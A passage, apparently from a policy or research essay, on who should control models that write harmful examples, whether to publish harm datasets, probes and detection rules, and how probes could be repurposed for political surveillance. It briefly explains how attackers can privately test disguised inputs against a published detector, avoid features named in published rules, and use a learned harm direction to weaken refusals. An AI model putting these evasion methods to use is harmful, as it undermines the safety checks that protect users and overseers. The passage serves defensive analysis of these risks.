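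Finally, a company that uses a language model to write harmful examples has to control who can use it. The model must be able to write what other models refuse to write, which makes it dangerous in itself. Anyone can claim in a prompt to be building a detector, and the model cannot check. Approval should therefore come from a person outside the conversation who knows who is asking, which policy the examples illustrate and how many the project needs. Under the planned British scheme for testers, ministers likewise decide who may test, and a tester's own statement of purpose is not enough.

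### Whether to publish

The best argument for publishing harmful examples is that outsiders can then find mistakes. Researchers could not have compared probes on HarmBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak if these collections had been private. Rao and colleagues complain that the developers of many earlier guard models, including Llama Guard, did not release their training data.

Rozenfeld and colleagues draw on computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules through tools such as Snort and YARA. They hope AI developers will share rules and example texts in the same way. The texts are not tied to a particular model, so each developer can run them through its own model and train its own detector. Small companies that could not afford to build their own collection would benefit most.

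The same openness helps people who want to avoid detection. Anyone who can run a copy of the detector can privately test disguised inputs until one passes, and the operator will not see the failed attempts that might have served as a warning. Published rules also show people what to avoid. For example, someone who has read GAVEL's rule for tax scams would know to leave out the threat. People can also use a learned harm direction to weaken a model's refusals.

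How much this matters depends on what the builder publishes. A probe's weights are of little direct use without the host model's activations. Anyone can run Llama and get its activations, so publishing a Llama probe's weights would help outsiders, both honest researchers and attackers, more than publishing a Claude probe's. A list of recent attacks that still work could be used the same day, whereas a list of ordinary harmful requests adds little to what a malicious person could think of alone.

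A builder could therefore publish the policy, the plain requests and the harmless look-alikes, and share the working attacks and the answers only with vetted researchers. The builder should also keep some test examples private, because developers may train on any public test set, deliberately or not, which would make their scores on it unreliable.

### The same method for other policies

A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels make, whether or not it concerns harm. A government or company could label criticism of itself as harmful and train a probe to find it in private conversations. This would take little compute, and the probe might catch critics who disguise what they mean.

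The campaign group Big Brother Watch raises a similar concern about proposals to scan images on people's phones. It warns of false positives on innocent family photographs and of governments repurposing the technology for wider surveillance. The worry about repurposing also applies to moderating a chatbot, even though the company owns the chatbot and the user owns the phone. Repurposing a probe would require only a new set of labels.

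Misinformation is one of the four main categories in WildGuardMix, and much false or disputed speech is legal. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that other people might prefer different categories. Even with no bad intent, a company that trains a probe on their data adopts their definition of misinformation, perhaps without having read it.

This is easier to notice in written rules than in labels. Anyone who reads GAVEL's election rule can see that it would cover a voter guide, but the same policy is hard to spot in 80,000 labelled examples. The duty to give users reasons might not expose it either, because an operator could cite a broad rule against misinformation whenever the probe flagged political criticism. An outside auditor would have a better chance by sending the system lawful messages from across the political spectrum, in matched pairs that differ only in whom they criticise, and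 comparing how often it flags each side.
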